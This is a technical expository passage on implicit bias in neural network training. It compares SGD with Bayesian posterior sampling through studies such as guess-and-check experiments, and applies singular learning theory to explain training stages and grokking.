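Deep linear networks show that the training algorithm does not always determine which function an overparameterized network learns. These networks apply several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. The result is equivalent to applying a single matrix, so the extra layers add no new functions, but they change the course of training.

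We can break the matrix that the network has to learn into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Corlouer and colleagues start from a known result for networks with two layers. If s is the strength of a pattern and a is how much of it the network has learned, then under certain conditions on the starting weights,

da/dt = 2(s − a)a.

The factor a produces the same compounding as the squares did. Suppose two patterns have strengths of 3 and 1, and both start at a = 0.001. The network has learned half of the stronger pattern at time 1.3 and half of the weaker one at time 3.5. When it has learned 99% of the stronger pattern, it has learned only 6% of the weaker one. The loss therefore falls in steps, with plateaus between them.

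Corlouer and colleagues added the noise of SGD to this analysis. The network still learned the patterns in order of strength, but each took longer. The noise along a pattern peaked before the network had fully learned it. If the training labels had no errors, the noise eventually vanished and SGD reached the same solution as gradient descent.

Here the data determine the whole matrix, so training affects the order and timing of learning but not the final function. The optimization-dynamics account is then algorithmic in just Marr's sense, like an account of which column a cash register adds first. Training does affect the final function if it stops at a plateau or the data are incomplete. When Woodworth and colleagues gave a two-layer network only some entries of a matrix made of a few patterns, the network recovered the missing entries if its initial weights were small but not if they were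 large.

### Writing the bias into the problem

A defender of Marr can reply that "reduce the loss" is not a full description of the learner's problem. For the model with squared parameters and a tiny initialization, we could say that the learner finds the weights that fit the data and have the smallest sum of absolute values. The computational level then specifies this function, and gradient descent is the algorithm that computes it, as in Marr's usual scheme. Bayesian theorists already describe problems this way. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note that Bayes' rule gives the best answer only relative to particular inductive biases, so a computational-level theory has to state some biases anyway.

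The reply works well in this case because the new description covers more than the result that prompted it. If the inputs (3, 1) should give 3, we can use the description to predict, without running the training, that it will end near the weights (1, 0), whereas the plain model would reach (0.9, 0.3). The description also implies that the learner will do well when few of the inputs matter.

The reply is weaker when the steps are finite. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's description has the right form, but we have to follow the algorithm through the whole of training to find the exact starting point it uses. Their bound on the shift still lets us approximate that point in advance. For the single ReLU unit, no exact description in terms of the weights exists, though the limit on the weights' length can still support guarantees about generalization. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a tutorial on the subject,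 suggests that a simple minimization rule will not describe implicit bias in every case.

We can always write the bias into the problem if the description may depend on the data. Vardi and Shamir point out in a footnote that we could give a penalty of 0 to whatever weights gradient descent returns for a dataset and a penalty of 1 to all others. Training then minimizes the penalty by definition. Such a description explains nothing, because it only lists what the algorithm did.

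Most proposals lie somewhere between this list and a formula like Q, and researchers can test them. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained network and estimate the penalty that, added to the loss, would have made its weights the best solution. At such a solution, the slope of the penalty must cancel the remaining slope of the loss. Their method recovered known penalties and the preference for small weights that early stopping produces. They also used it to measure a similar effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

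The one-weight network from earlier shows why a good fit is not enough. After three steps its weight was 2.35. A penalty of 1.1w² accounts for that stopping point, but so does a penalty of 5.2|w|, and the two give different results on other data. Rudoler and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the feature that the penalty is supposed to explain with the estimated penalty, then retraining to see whether the same network results. They caution that even if it does, this does not show that the original training used the penalty.

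An after-the-fact description can thus correctly describe what the learner computes, provided it also holds for new data, but it does not automatically give Marr's "why". If an engineer picks a tiny starting scale because only a few inputs are likely to matter, sparsity is part of the problem the engineer set. Otherwise, the same bias is a side effect of the method and may or may not suit the task. When McCoy and Griffiths distilled a prior into a network's starting weights, they followed the order Marr assumed, stating the bias first and then looking for training that would implement it. In most work on implicit bias, researchers start with the training method and have to discover what problem it solves.

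## Whether gradient training and random sampling learn the same functions

In models with only two weights, gradient descent sometimes gives the same answer as the posterior and sometimes a different one. Nobody can work out both answers by hand for a network like the digit classifier, so researchers compare them by experiment. The result matters because the Bayesian-posterior and optimization-dynamics accounts are both used here to explain why trained networks do well on new data.

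Under the volume hypothesis, which is the Bayesian answer, most weight settings that fit the training data also generalize well, so almost any method of finding a setting that fits would work. The rival answer is that few of the settings that fit the data generalize well, and that SGD reaches those few because of its implicit bias.

### The test and its cost

The test compares two groups of networks with the same architecture and training data. Researchers train the first group with SGD from random starting weights. For the second, they draw weights at random until a network labels every training picture correctly, which amounts to sampling from the posterior.

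The strictest test is whether each function appears equally often among networks trained with SGD and randomly sampled networks. A looser test is whether the two groups have the same average accuracy on new pictures. A large difference in accuracy is enough to show that SGD does not sample from the posterior, but equal accuracy is weak evidence that it does, because the two groups can still make different mistakes.

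Guessing networks at random until one labels all 5,000 digits correctly would take far too many tries. A network that labeled digits by chance would get one picture right one time in ten, and all 5,000 right one time in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Random networks do better than chance, but not by nearly enough to make guessing practical. Every experiment therefore either replaces the guessing with a method that takes less computation or uses a much smaller task.

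### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues used a formula instead of guessing. In their main task, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 training pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks per experiment, usually stopping each one as soon as it made no training errors, and recorded how each network labeled 100 test pictures. They estimated P_SGD(f | D) as the share of networks that produced a given set of 100 labels.

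Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior P(f | D) with a Gaussian process. Each output of a random network is a sum over many hidden units, so in a very wide network the outputs for any set of pictures follow a joint bell curve, much as the total of many dice follows a bell curve. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two pictures are correlated. Suppose each output has mean 0 and variance 1, and two similar pictures have a correlation of 0.9. If the first output is fixed at 1, the second is centered on 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so it is positive about 98% of the time. They did the same calculation with 10,000 training pictures to get a distribution over test labels, and drew a million samples from it.

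The two methods largely agreed. The SGD networks mislabeled 1.88% of the test pictures on average, and the posterior samples 1.61%. The two groups shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible functions, a few dozen covered 90% of both groups. A function's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. That is close for a quantity that ranges over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it predicts the frequency of any one function only loosely, since a function with a posterior probability of 2% could turn up in 1% of trained networks or in 10%.

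The posterior even predicted SGD better than the neural tangent kernel, an idealized theory of training that describes gradient descent with tiny steps in an infinitely wide network. Only 65.8% of the SGD networks learned a function that appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the upper atmosphere, and for several optimizers. They concede that training has second-order effects. For example, when they trained with Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the step size then reduced it to 2.14%. The posterior is the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain these differences. They therefore distinguish why networks with so many weights generalize at all, which they think the posterior explains, from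 how to improve a decent network.

The two methods agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 pictures, but the agreement broke down when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training pictures random labels. Trained networks then mislabeled 13.4% of the test pictures, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The researchers suggest that with clean labels, a few functions take up so much of weight space that training is almost certain to find them, whereas with corrupted labels, the functions' volumes are more even and other influences on training have more effect.

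The design has two other limitations. Networks that agree on the 100 test pictures (50 in some experiments) may disagree on others. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the result therefore does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used fairly wide layers to stay close to the infinite-width limit.

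### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) actually guessed weights at random, a method they called "guess and check". To make this feasible, they used only two kinds of picture and between 2 and 32 training examples. The network was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. They confirmed that it could fit every training picture and still mislabel all 10,000 test pictures, so fitting the training data did not guarantee generalization. Even so, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new pictures as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this.

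However, they compared only networks with similar losses. In a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledged that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because most guessed networks have higher losses. The restriction makes sense for testing whether networks with the same loss generalize equally well regardless of how they were found. But the comparison doesn't show that SGD samples from the posterior, because training can also differ from random sampling by reaching a lower loss.

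Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found that the starting weights used by Chiang and colleagues had lowered SGD's accuracy. With those weights and 16 training pictures of 0s and 7s, networks trained by SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and networks found by guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve.

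This happens because large weights can stop training early. Suppose the score for the correct digit is 1 higher than the score for the other digit. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.31, and the slope of the loss with respect to this lead is −0.27. If we multiply the weights of the output layer by ten, the lead becomes 10 and the network's label stays the same, but the slope becomes about 6,000 times shallower. SGD then barely changes the weights and stops close to its first fit. Guess and check uses only the network's labels, which don't depend on the scale of a layer's weights.

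Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from guessed networks that already fit the training pictures, and almost all of them became more accurate on new pictures. So on this task, networks that generalize as well as those trained with SGD take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved SGD but had little effect on guess and check or on the chance that a random network would fit the training data. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same, so they attributed the harm from depth to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guess and check as well, but that finding relied on comparing networks with similar losses. When Peleg and Hein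 adjusted the losses for the scale of the weights in a different way, the trend reversed, so they based their conclusions on average accuracy.

### Larger training sets

An experiment with at most 32 pictures cannot show what happens with thousands. To study larger training sets, some researchers have borrowed the Wang-Landau algorithm from physics. It estimates how much of weight space has each combination of training and test accuracy, including combinations that guessing would almost never find. In a simple version, every weight is either 1 or −1, and the algorithm works as follows:

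1. Start with equal estimates of the number of weight settings for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few weights at random. If the estimate for the new combination is lower than for the old one, accept the change. If it is, say, four times higher, accept the change one time in four.
3. Raise the estimate for the combination where the search now stands.
4. Repeat until the search has visited all the combinations about equally often, then continue with smaller and smaller adjustments.

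Common combinations need high estimates to keep the search from staying there, so the final estimates show their relative volumes.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a variant of this method on four tasks. They found that typical low-loss networks generalized at least as well as networks trained by SGD, though the advantage shrank in wider networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also reported that typical networks that fit the training data were much more accurate than trained ones.

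Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that these results conflict with Peleg and Hein's because the training sets differed in size. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 pictures from all ten classes of MNIST, using networks with weights of 1 or −1. Some runs took more than 600 hours. Their basic network, with 75,958 weights, had these accuracies:

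| Training pictures | Random sampling | SGD | SGD's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

The trend was less regular in other cases. Pakman and colleagues tested three architectures on both MNIST and pictures of clothing. In all six cases, SGD's advantage shrank as the number of pictures increased from 30 to 300, but in three of them it grew slightly from 300 to 600, and random sampling never matched SGD's accuracy. SGD's accuracy also varied considerably, by 8 points either way for the basic network with 300 pictures.

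Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more training data also depends on how it is measured. Gradient descent on all the training pictures at once was 30.2 percentage points more accurate than random sampling with 30 pictures, but only 13.5 points more accurate with 600. Over the same range, random sampling went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to making 2.2 times as many. As both methods improve, the difference in percentage points tends to shrink even if one method keeps making twice as many errors.

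It is also unclear whether the size of the training set explains the earlier conflict. Yang and colleagues trained on only 250 MNIST pictures, which is within the range that Pakman and colleagues tested, but Yang's network had just 362 weights. A network with fewer than two weights per picture has much less room for bad solutions than one with hundreds per picture, so the results may differ partly because of network size.

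Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling usually became slightly more accurate in wider networks. But SGD improved more, so with 300 or 600 pictures its advantage was larger in the wide network than in the basic one. Depth had mixed effects. These networks are still tiny, and their weights of 1 or −1 require a special training method, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

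### What can be proved about width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, in which a network learns a table of numbers as a product of smaller tables. They proved that guess and check generalizes better as the network gets deeper but worse as it gets wider, which makes it inferior to gradient descent in this setting.

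A two-by-two table with one missing entry suggests why. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 2. If the rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry is 4. A two-layer network of width one has a weight for each row and a weight for each column, and computes each entry by multiplying the two. Any such network that fits the three known entries must put 4 in the gap. In a network of width 1,000, each entry is the sum of 1,000 such products. With random weights, the four entries are then almost independent, so we learn little about the fourth from fitting the other three, and randomly sampled networks that fit the known entries fill the gap with values scattered around zero. Depth has the opposite effect, because one pattern tends to dominate the product of many random matrices. The rows then become nearly proportional, and the missing entry is usually close to 4.

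The results for depth do not hold for all networks, since Peleg and Hein found that extra layers made guess and check perform worse on images. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the question in their title may have no simple answer, even in simple settings.

Other theorists have asked when guess and check works at all. Suppose a fraction p of all weight settings label every picture correctly, and call a setting bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of pictures. Each training picture eliminates, on average, at least a fraction ε of the remaining bad settings. After n pictures, the bad settings that still fit the data occupy less than about e^(−εn) of weight space, while all the correct settings remain. Bad settings are therefore a small minority of the remaining settings once e^(−εn) is much smaller than p. With p = 10⁻²⁰ and 5,000 pictures, for example, on average at least 99% of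 the remaining volume belongs to networks that mislabel no more than about 1% of new pictures. Good solutions can be extremely rare before training and still make up most of the settings that fit the training data.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, show how large p can be when a small network could do the task. Suppose that 10 units per layer are enough but the actual network has 1,000. It can copy the small network by using only 10 units in each layer. The weights into those 10 units have to be right, but the weights into the other 990 can take almost any value. These make up 990,000 of the million weights between two layers, so the same function appears in a large region of weight space.

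If the small network has width w and depth d and the large one has width W and depth D, the error of a random fitting network is at most roughly proportional to

wdWD / n,

apart from logarithmic factors. Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024 for weights limited to a discrete set of values. With continuous weights, exact copies have zero volume, because a weight has no chance of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang solve this by showing that approximate copies are enough. They also allow for some incorrect training labels, but if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error grows in proportion to that share times W. For a network with 1,000 units per layer, it is useless once more than about 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

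The theorem shows that generalization does not always require a clever optimizer, but it doesn't analyze SGD, so it doesn't show that SGD matches random sampling. The bound also weakens as the network gets wider, so it is consistent with Alexander and colleagues' result but cannot explain why width helps SGD. It is far too loose to guarantee anything for the digit classifier with 5,000 training pictures. The theorem also assumes that a small network could do the task, which is a claim about handwriting that mathematics alone cannot prove.

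### Networks too large to sample

Guess and check is infeasible for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a very small language model. They estimate that the chance of drawing it, or a nearby network that makes almost the same predictions, from its distribution of starting weights is about 1 in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. To get the estimate, they moved away from the trained weights in many directions, measured how far they could go before the predictions changed noticeably, and calculated a volume from the distances.

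These numbers are extreme because differences in extent multiply across weights. If one region extends twice as far as another along each of the digit classifier's 79,510 weights, its volume is about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as large. The tiny probability for Pythia is therefore not evidence against the volume hypothesis, which is only about the relative volumes of different solutions. Scherlis and Belrose also found evidence for the hypothesis, since networks that had overfitted their training data had smaller volumes than networks that generalized well.

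They still think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They propose a weaker claim, that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, though the distribution within each region may differ from the posterior. That claim would be enough to predict the label of the smudged 3 if all the networks in a region gave it the same label.

A large volume also does not guarantee the best generalization. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on all 60,000 MNIST training images and others on only 600. All the networks fit the 600 images, but those trained on the full set generalized far better. They also occupied much smaller regions when volume was measured on the 600 images alone, which could explain why training on 600 images never finds them. More data shrank nearly all the regions, but it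 shrank those of the networks that generalized worse faster than the others.

On two other tasks, modular arithmetic and separating points on a spiral, Fan and colleagues found that training did not end in the largest region they measured. They point out that many small regions with similar accuracy could still have a larger total volume. This defense is reasonable, but it means that measuring regions one at a time cannot refute the volume hypothesis. Their method also follows only straight lines from the trained weights, so it misses parts of a region that those lines cannot reach without leaving the region.

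### How close is close enough

Whether SGD approximates the posterior depends on how close an approximation we require. In Peleg and Hein's test with 16 pictures, guess and check reached 82.8% accuracy and SGD reached 96.3%, where chance would give 50%. Random sampling therefore accounts for about 70% of SGD's improvement over chance, which seems to support the volume hypothesis. But SGD also makes almost four-fifths fewer errors than guess and check, as we might expect if implicit bias matters. The posterior explains much of why these networks generalize, but it predicts the error rate of SGD poorly.

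Pakman and colleagues describe the biases from training and architecture as complementary, with training mattering more when data are scarce and architecture more as data increase. They also argue that the volume of good solutions doesn't fundamentally explain generalization, because whether a function generalizes depends on the new data as well as on the network. In their view, that volume is large because networks are biased toward simple functions.

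We cannot determine whether the approximation condition holds just by assigning the posterior to the computational level and SGD to the algorithmic level. Mingard and colleagues' networks nearly met the condition when the labels were clean and clearly failed it when 20% of the labels were random, but the level assignments were the same in both cases. Changing a network's width or depth can also affect whether the condition holds without changing the levels.

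With corrupted labels, the posterior samples were more accurate than the trained networks, as we would expect if training imperfectly approximated ideal inference. But with 16 clean pictures, SGD was more accurate than random samples from the posterior. A Bayesian would average the predictions of many such samples, which might narrow the gap. If SGD were still more accurate, anyone who treats this posterior as the ideal would have to count that higher accuracy as a failure to approximate it.

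## Whether training passes through the stages the posterior predicts

Mingard and colleagues and their critics compared SGD with the posterior only at the end of training. The posterior changes as examples arrive, so a Bayesian theory also describes the course of learning. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators, predicts that in neural networks the posterior jumps from one kind of solution to another. Many researchers now apply the theory to the course of training. If SGD makes the same jumps, the posterior can help explain how a network develops as well as which solution it reaches.

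### Fit and complexity

Classical statistics assumes that any change to a model's weights changes the function it computes. Under this assumption, the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the best weights as examples accumulate. Neural networks break this assumption. For instance, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

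Singular learning theory measures how much freedom of this kind a solution leaves. The nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w², making ε a hundred times smaller makes the range of acceptable weights ten times narrower, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the range becomes only about three times narrower, and λ is ¼. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient therefore means the solution is simple, in the sense that few weights need precise values.

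The posterior probability of a region of weight space depends on its free energy, F. With n training examples,

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

where L is the average loss per example at the region's best weights, log is the natural logarithm, and c collects terms that hardly change with n, including the effect of the prior. Lower free energy means more posterior probability, by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit.

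The first term measures fit. If the loss is a negative log probability, the best weights give the whole dataset a probability of e^(−nL). The second term penalizes solutions that need precise weights. After n examples, weights whose average loss is within roughly 1/n of the best remain plausible. They fill a volume of about n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

Since n grows much faster than log n, the region with the lowest loss eventually has the most probability, however complex it is. With few examples, a simpler region can have more probability despite its higher loss. The posterior jumps from one region to the other at the sample size where their free energies cross.

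### Five corners or six

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network with only 18 parameters. The network has six inputs, two hidden units and six outputs, and it has to reproduce its inputs. Only one input is active at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. Each input has two weights, one for each hidden unit, so we can draw them as an arrow in a plane. The network uses the same two weights to compute the corresponding output, adds a constant for that output, and replaces negative results with zero.

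In one arrangement, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network ignores the sixth input. If one of the five inputs is 1, its own output is 1.09, the outputs for the neighboring corners are 0.14, and the others are zero. If the sixth input is 1, every output is zero. The average squared error is 0.06874, about four-fifths of it from the ignored input. In another arrangement, six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon. An input of 1 then gives 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at its neighbors. This is less precise than the pentagon is for its five inputs, but the network uses all six inputs, and its average squared error is lower, at 0.04819.

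For these two arrangements, the local learning coefficient is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights raises the loss. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves the hexagon with 17 such directions and a coefficient of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its constant can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and leaves 14, for a coefficient of 7.

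If we ignore the constant c, the free energies are:

| Training examples | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

The switch comes at about 445 examples, where the hexagon's advantage in fit, 0.02055n, equals its extra penalty for complexity, 1.5 log n.

The prior delays the switch. Chen and colleagues used a bell-shaped prior that favors small weights, and the hexagon has longer arrows and larger constants than the pentagon. The prior therefore adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's, which moves the predicted switch to 601 examples.

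The prediction also depends on a factor of two. Chen and colleagues' formula for the probability of the data contains half the squared error, but their calculation uses the full squared errors, 0.06874 and 0.04819. Halving them would put the switch at about 1,010 examples if we ignore the prior and about 1,320 if we include it.

Chen and colleagues then sampled weights from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and classified each sample by the number of corners its arrows formed. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. This agrees well with the predicted 601 if their sampler also left out the half. If the sampler included it, the formula was wrong by a factor of about two.

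### What SGD does in the same network

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. Some runs started close to a four-sided arrangement, and another 400 started from weights drawn from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss often stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. On the plateaus, the weights were close to polygons of the kinds Chen and colleagues had identified in their analysis of the posterior. With each drop in the loss, the estimated local learning coefficient rose.

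The same polygons appear in both processes because they are points where the slope of the loss is zero. SGD slows down near such points, and posterior probability tends to collect around them too.

The moves between polygons match less well. For 1,000 examples, the formula as Chen and colleagues applied it gives the hexagon about 1,700 times the posterior probability of the pentagon, but they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some runs kept the pentagon and set the ignored sixth output to a small positive constant that approximates its average value. This reduces the loss to 0.06180 and raises the coefficient to 8.5. According to the formula, the posterior favors this change only above about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon is already far more probable than either version of the pentagon.

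Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training moves from one region to another, the posterior shifts between the same two regions, in the same direction, at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under it, the posterior can also make shifts that training does not, because two regions may lie far apart or have a high barrier of loss between them. The switch from pentagon to hexagon may be one of these, or SGD may make it too rarely for anyone to have seen it.

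The hypothesis could be shown false, since it usually requires the coefficient to rise when training reduces the loss. Otherwise, the new region would have had more posterior probability at every sample size. Chen and colleagues' analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the moves they saw. Those two were inconclusive because the predicted switches come at such small sample sizes that minor terms in the formula determine the result. The hypothesis does not predict when training will make a move or which of several possible moves it will make.

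### Examples are not training steps

The posterior's stages depend on the number of examples, whereas SGD's stages depend on the number of training steps. The digit classifier trains on the same 5,000 pictures throughout, so the posterior is a single distribution that does not change during training. Researchers therefore have to vary the size of the dataset to see the posterior jump, but they can see SGD jump while training on one dataset.

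In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet, a co-author of the toy-model study, said that nobody had rigorously justified the step from the posterior's stages to those of training. He treated the similarity between them as a prediction to test. In language models with about three million weights, he and his colleagues had found four or five stages of training, most of which were hard to see in the loss alone. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the posterior's relation to SGD conjectural.

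A more demanding test is whether free energy predicts when a transition happens. In chemistry, the height of an energy barrier predicts how fast a reaction proceeds. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) looked for a similar relation between the change in free energy and how long training takes to make a transition. The evidence was mixed, both in the toy model and in networks that learned a form of arithmetic.

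Training dynamics alone may also explain the stages. The earlier account of staged learning in deep linear networks, for example, did not use a posterior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents this kind of explanation separately from singular learning theory. Staged learning, from simple to complex, is therefore not enough to show that a Bayesian transition lies behind each stage.

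### SGD as an approximate sampler

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) connects the two processes directly by deriving the posterior from the steps of SGD for the last part of training. If the step size stays constant, SGD reaches the neighborhood of a minimum and then keeps moving around it, because its random batches add noise. Over time, the weights it visits form a bell curve.

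With one weight, we can compare this curve with the posterior. Suppose the loss near the minimum is ½aw², the slope measured on a single example has variance C, and each batch has S examples. With step size η, the weights that SGD visits have variance

ηC / (2Sa).

The posterior for n examples has variance 1/(na). The posterior and SGD's distribution are both narrower where the loss curves more steeply, and they are identical if the step size η equals 2S/(nC), where S is the batch size. For 5,000 pictures, batches of 50 and C = 1, they match at a step size of 0.02. A step size of 0.04 would make SGD's variance twice the posterior's.

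This result shows what engineers can make SGD do. An ordinary training run uses a step size chosen to reduce the loss quickly, which would generally give a curve that is too wide or too narrow. With several weights, SGD with a single step size can match the posterior exactly only if the noise in the slope is equally strong in every direction. Mandt and colleagues therefore also consider giving different weights different step sizes.

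Mandt and colleagues' derivation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is roughly constant near the minimum, that steps are small, and that the loss rises in every direction like the sides of a bowl. The last assumption fails for the pentagon, where the loss is flat in four directions. They also note that little can be said in general about the early phase, when SGD is still searching for a minimum. So their result cannot explain moves from one polygon to another.

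### A posterior limited by what SGD can reach

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) replaces the bowl with a more complicated landscape. It compares the weights late in training to a particle drifting through a porous material such as soil. Low-loss weights are the pores. The local learning coefficient describes how much room there is in the pores, and the spectral dimension describes how quickly SGD spreads through them. Together, these two quantities determine a diffusion coefficient κ for the region.

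If SGD reaches a steady state there, the probability of finding it at weights w is proportional to e^(−L(w)/κ), up to a scaling of the loss. The likelihood of n examples is e^(−nL(w)), so SGD's distribution is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nκ), which is tempering with T = nκ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD is roughly Bayesian except that it concentrates on the solutions it can reach.

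The derivation needs large batches, small steps, a steady state, and a diffusion coefficient that is nearly constant across the region. Because of the last condition, the result applies only within single regions and doesn't determine how often SGD enters each one. SGD's steady state also contains only the loss, so the theorist has to multiply in a prior to get a posterior, and can choose any prior.

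To test the result, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and a sampler of the posterior landed in each. SGD landed in one cluster more often than the sampler did, but after they corrected for tempering, the two distributions agreed almost perfectly.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the posterior sampler started from the best SGD solutions, so it was unlikely to find regions that SGD never visits. The length scale that sets κ was also chosen to fit the theory to the observed SGD solutions.

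They also tested the prediction that the spectral dimension never exceeds the local learning coefficient, and confirmed it for several image classifiers and small language models. However, they calculated the spectral dimension by multiplying the learning coefficient by twice the exponent with which the weights' distance from their starting point grows over time. The coefficient therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the test shows only that this distance grows no faster than the square root of time, as it would in an ordinary random walk.

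Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that the theory does not fully cover Adam, or training in which the weights make sudden large jumps.

### Why SGD would seek simple solutions

Skeptics doubt that anything makes SGD move toward the regions where the posterior concentrates. A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory*, an online post, accepted that SGD finds broad valleys but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the special points where valleys meet. Another commenter gave the example of a model that multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and has loss w₁²w₂². The loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the best solutions form two lines that cross at (0, 0). With enough data, the posterior concentrates around the crossing, because more of the weights near it have almost zero loss.

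*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. Suppose training has reached w₂ = 0 with w₁ still positive, and noise keeps moving both weights. Whenever the noise moves w₂ away from zero, shrinking w₁ also reduces the loss. On average, this pulls w₁ toward zero with a strength proportional to 1/w₁, so the pull is 20 times as strong at 0.1 as at 2. Eventually the weights reach the crossing and stay there. Larsson's analysis suggests the same drift toward lower learning coefficients occurs for a wide class of losses.

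This answers the objection only for an idealized form of SGD. Larsson assumes noise of equal strength in every direction and a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU units. He has not yet proved that training converges to the process he describes. The drift appears as the step size shrinks while the dataset stays fixed, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns growing datasets.

In the two-line example, the drift does not affect predictions, because every point on both lines computes the same function. Drift matters when solutions that fit the training data equally well differ on new data, as in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but learns to generalize only much later. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues studied grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), using networks that add numbers from 0 to 52 and wrap around at 53, so that 50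 + 10 gives 7. In 100 runs, the local learning coefficient, estimated from training data alone, typically rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. They suggest that SGD moved from a complex solution that memorized the sums to a simpler one that generalized.

Cullen and colleagues explicitly avoid treating sample size as training time. In their account, the free energy ranks the solutions, and the training dynamics determine when the network moves between them. The support for the ranking comes from measurement, because their formulas give the opposite order for this network, with a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for memorizing and about 81,000 for a typical solution that generalizes. These figures are hard to compare because the first treats one layer as frozen and the second does not, but they don't show that the coefficient should fall from memorizing to generalizing.

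If the learning coefficient does fall during grokking, that is a problem for the antecedent hypothesis. Apart from the constant terms, a solution with a lower coefficient and no higher loss has lower free energy at every sample size, so only those terms could make the posterior switch to it.

### Doubts about the theory itself

Some critics think the free energy formula explains too little even if SGD follows the posterior. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) is skeptical that it explains generalization. As a counterexample, he sets up an overparameterized model that learns polynomials so that a less plausible-looking curve has the lower coefficient. The coefficient measures simplicity relative to a particular parameter-function map, so it may not suit the task, just as a prior taken from the architecture may not. In the comments on Skalse's post, a defender of the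 theory agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data, but thought its present value lay in the study of transitions.

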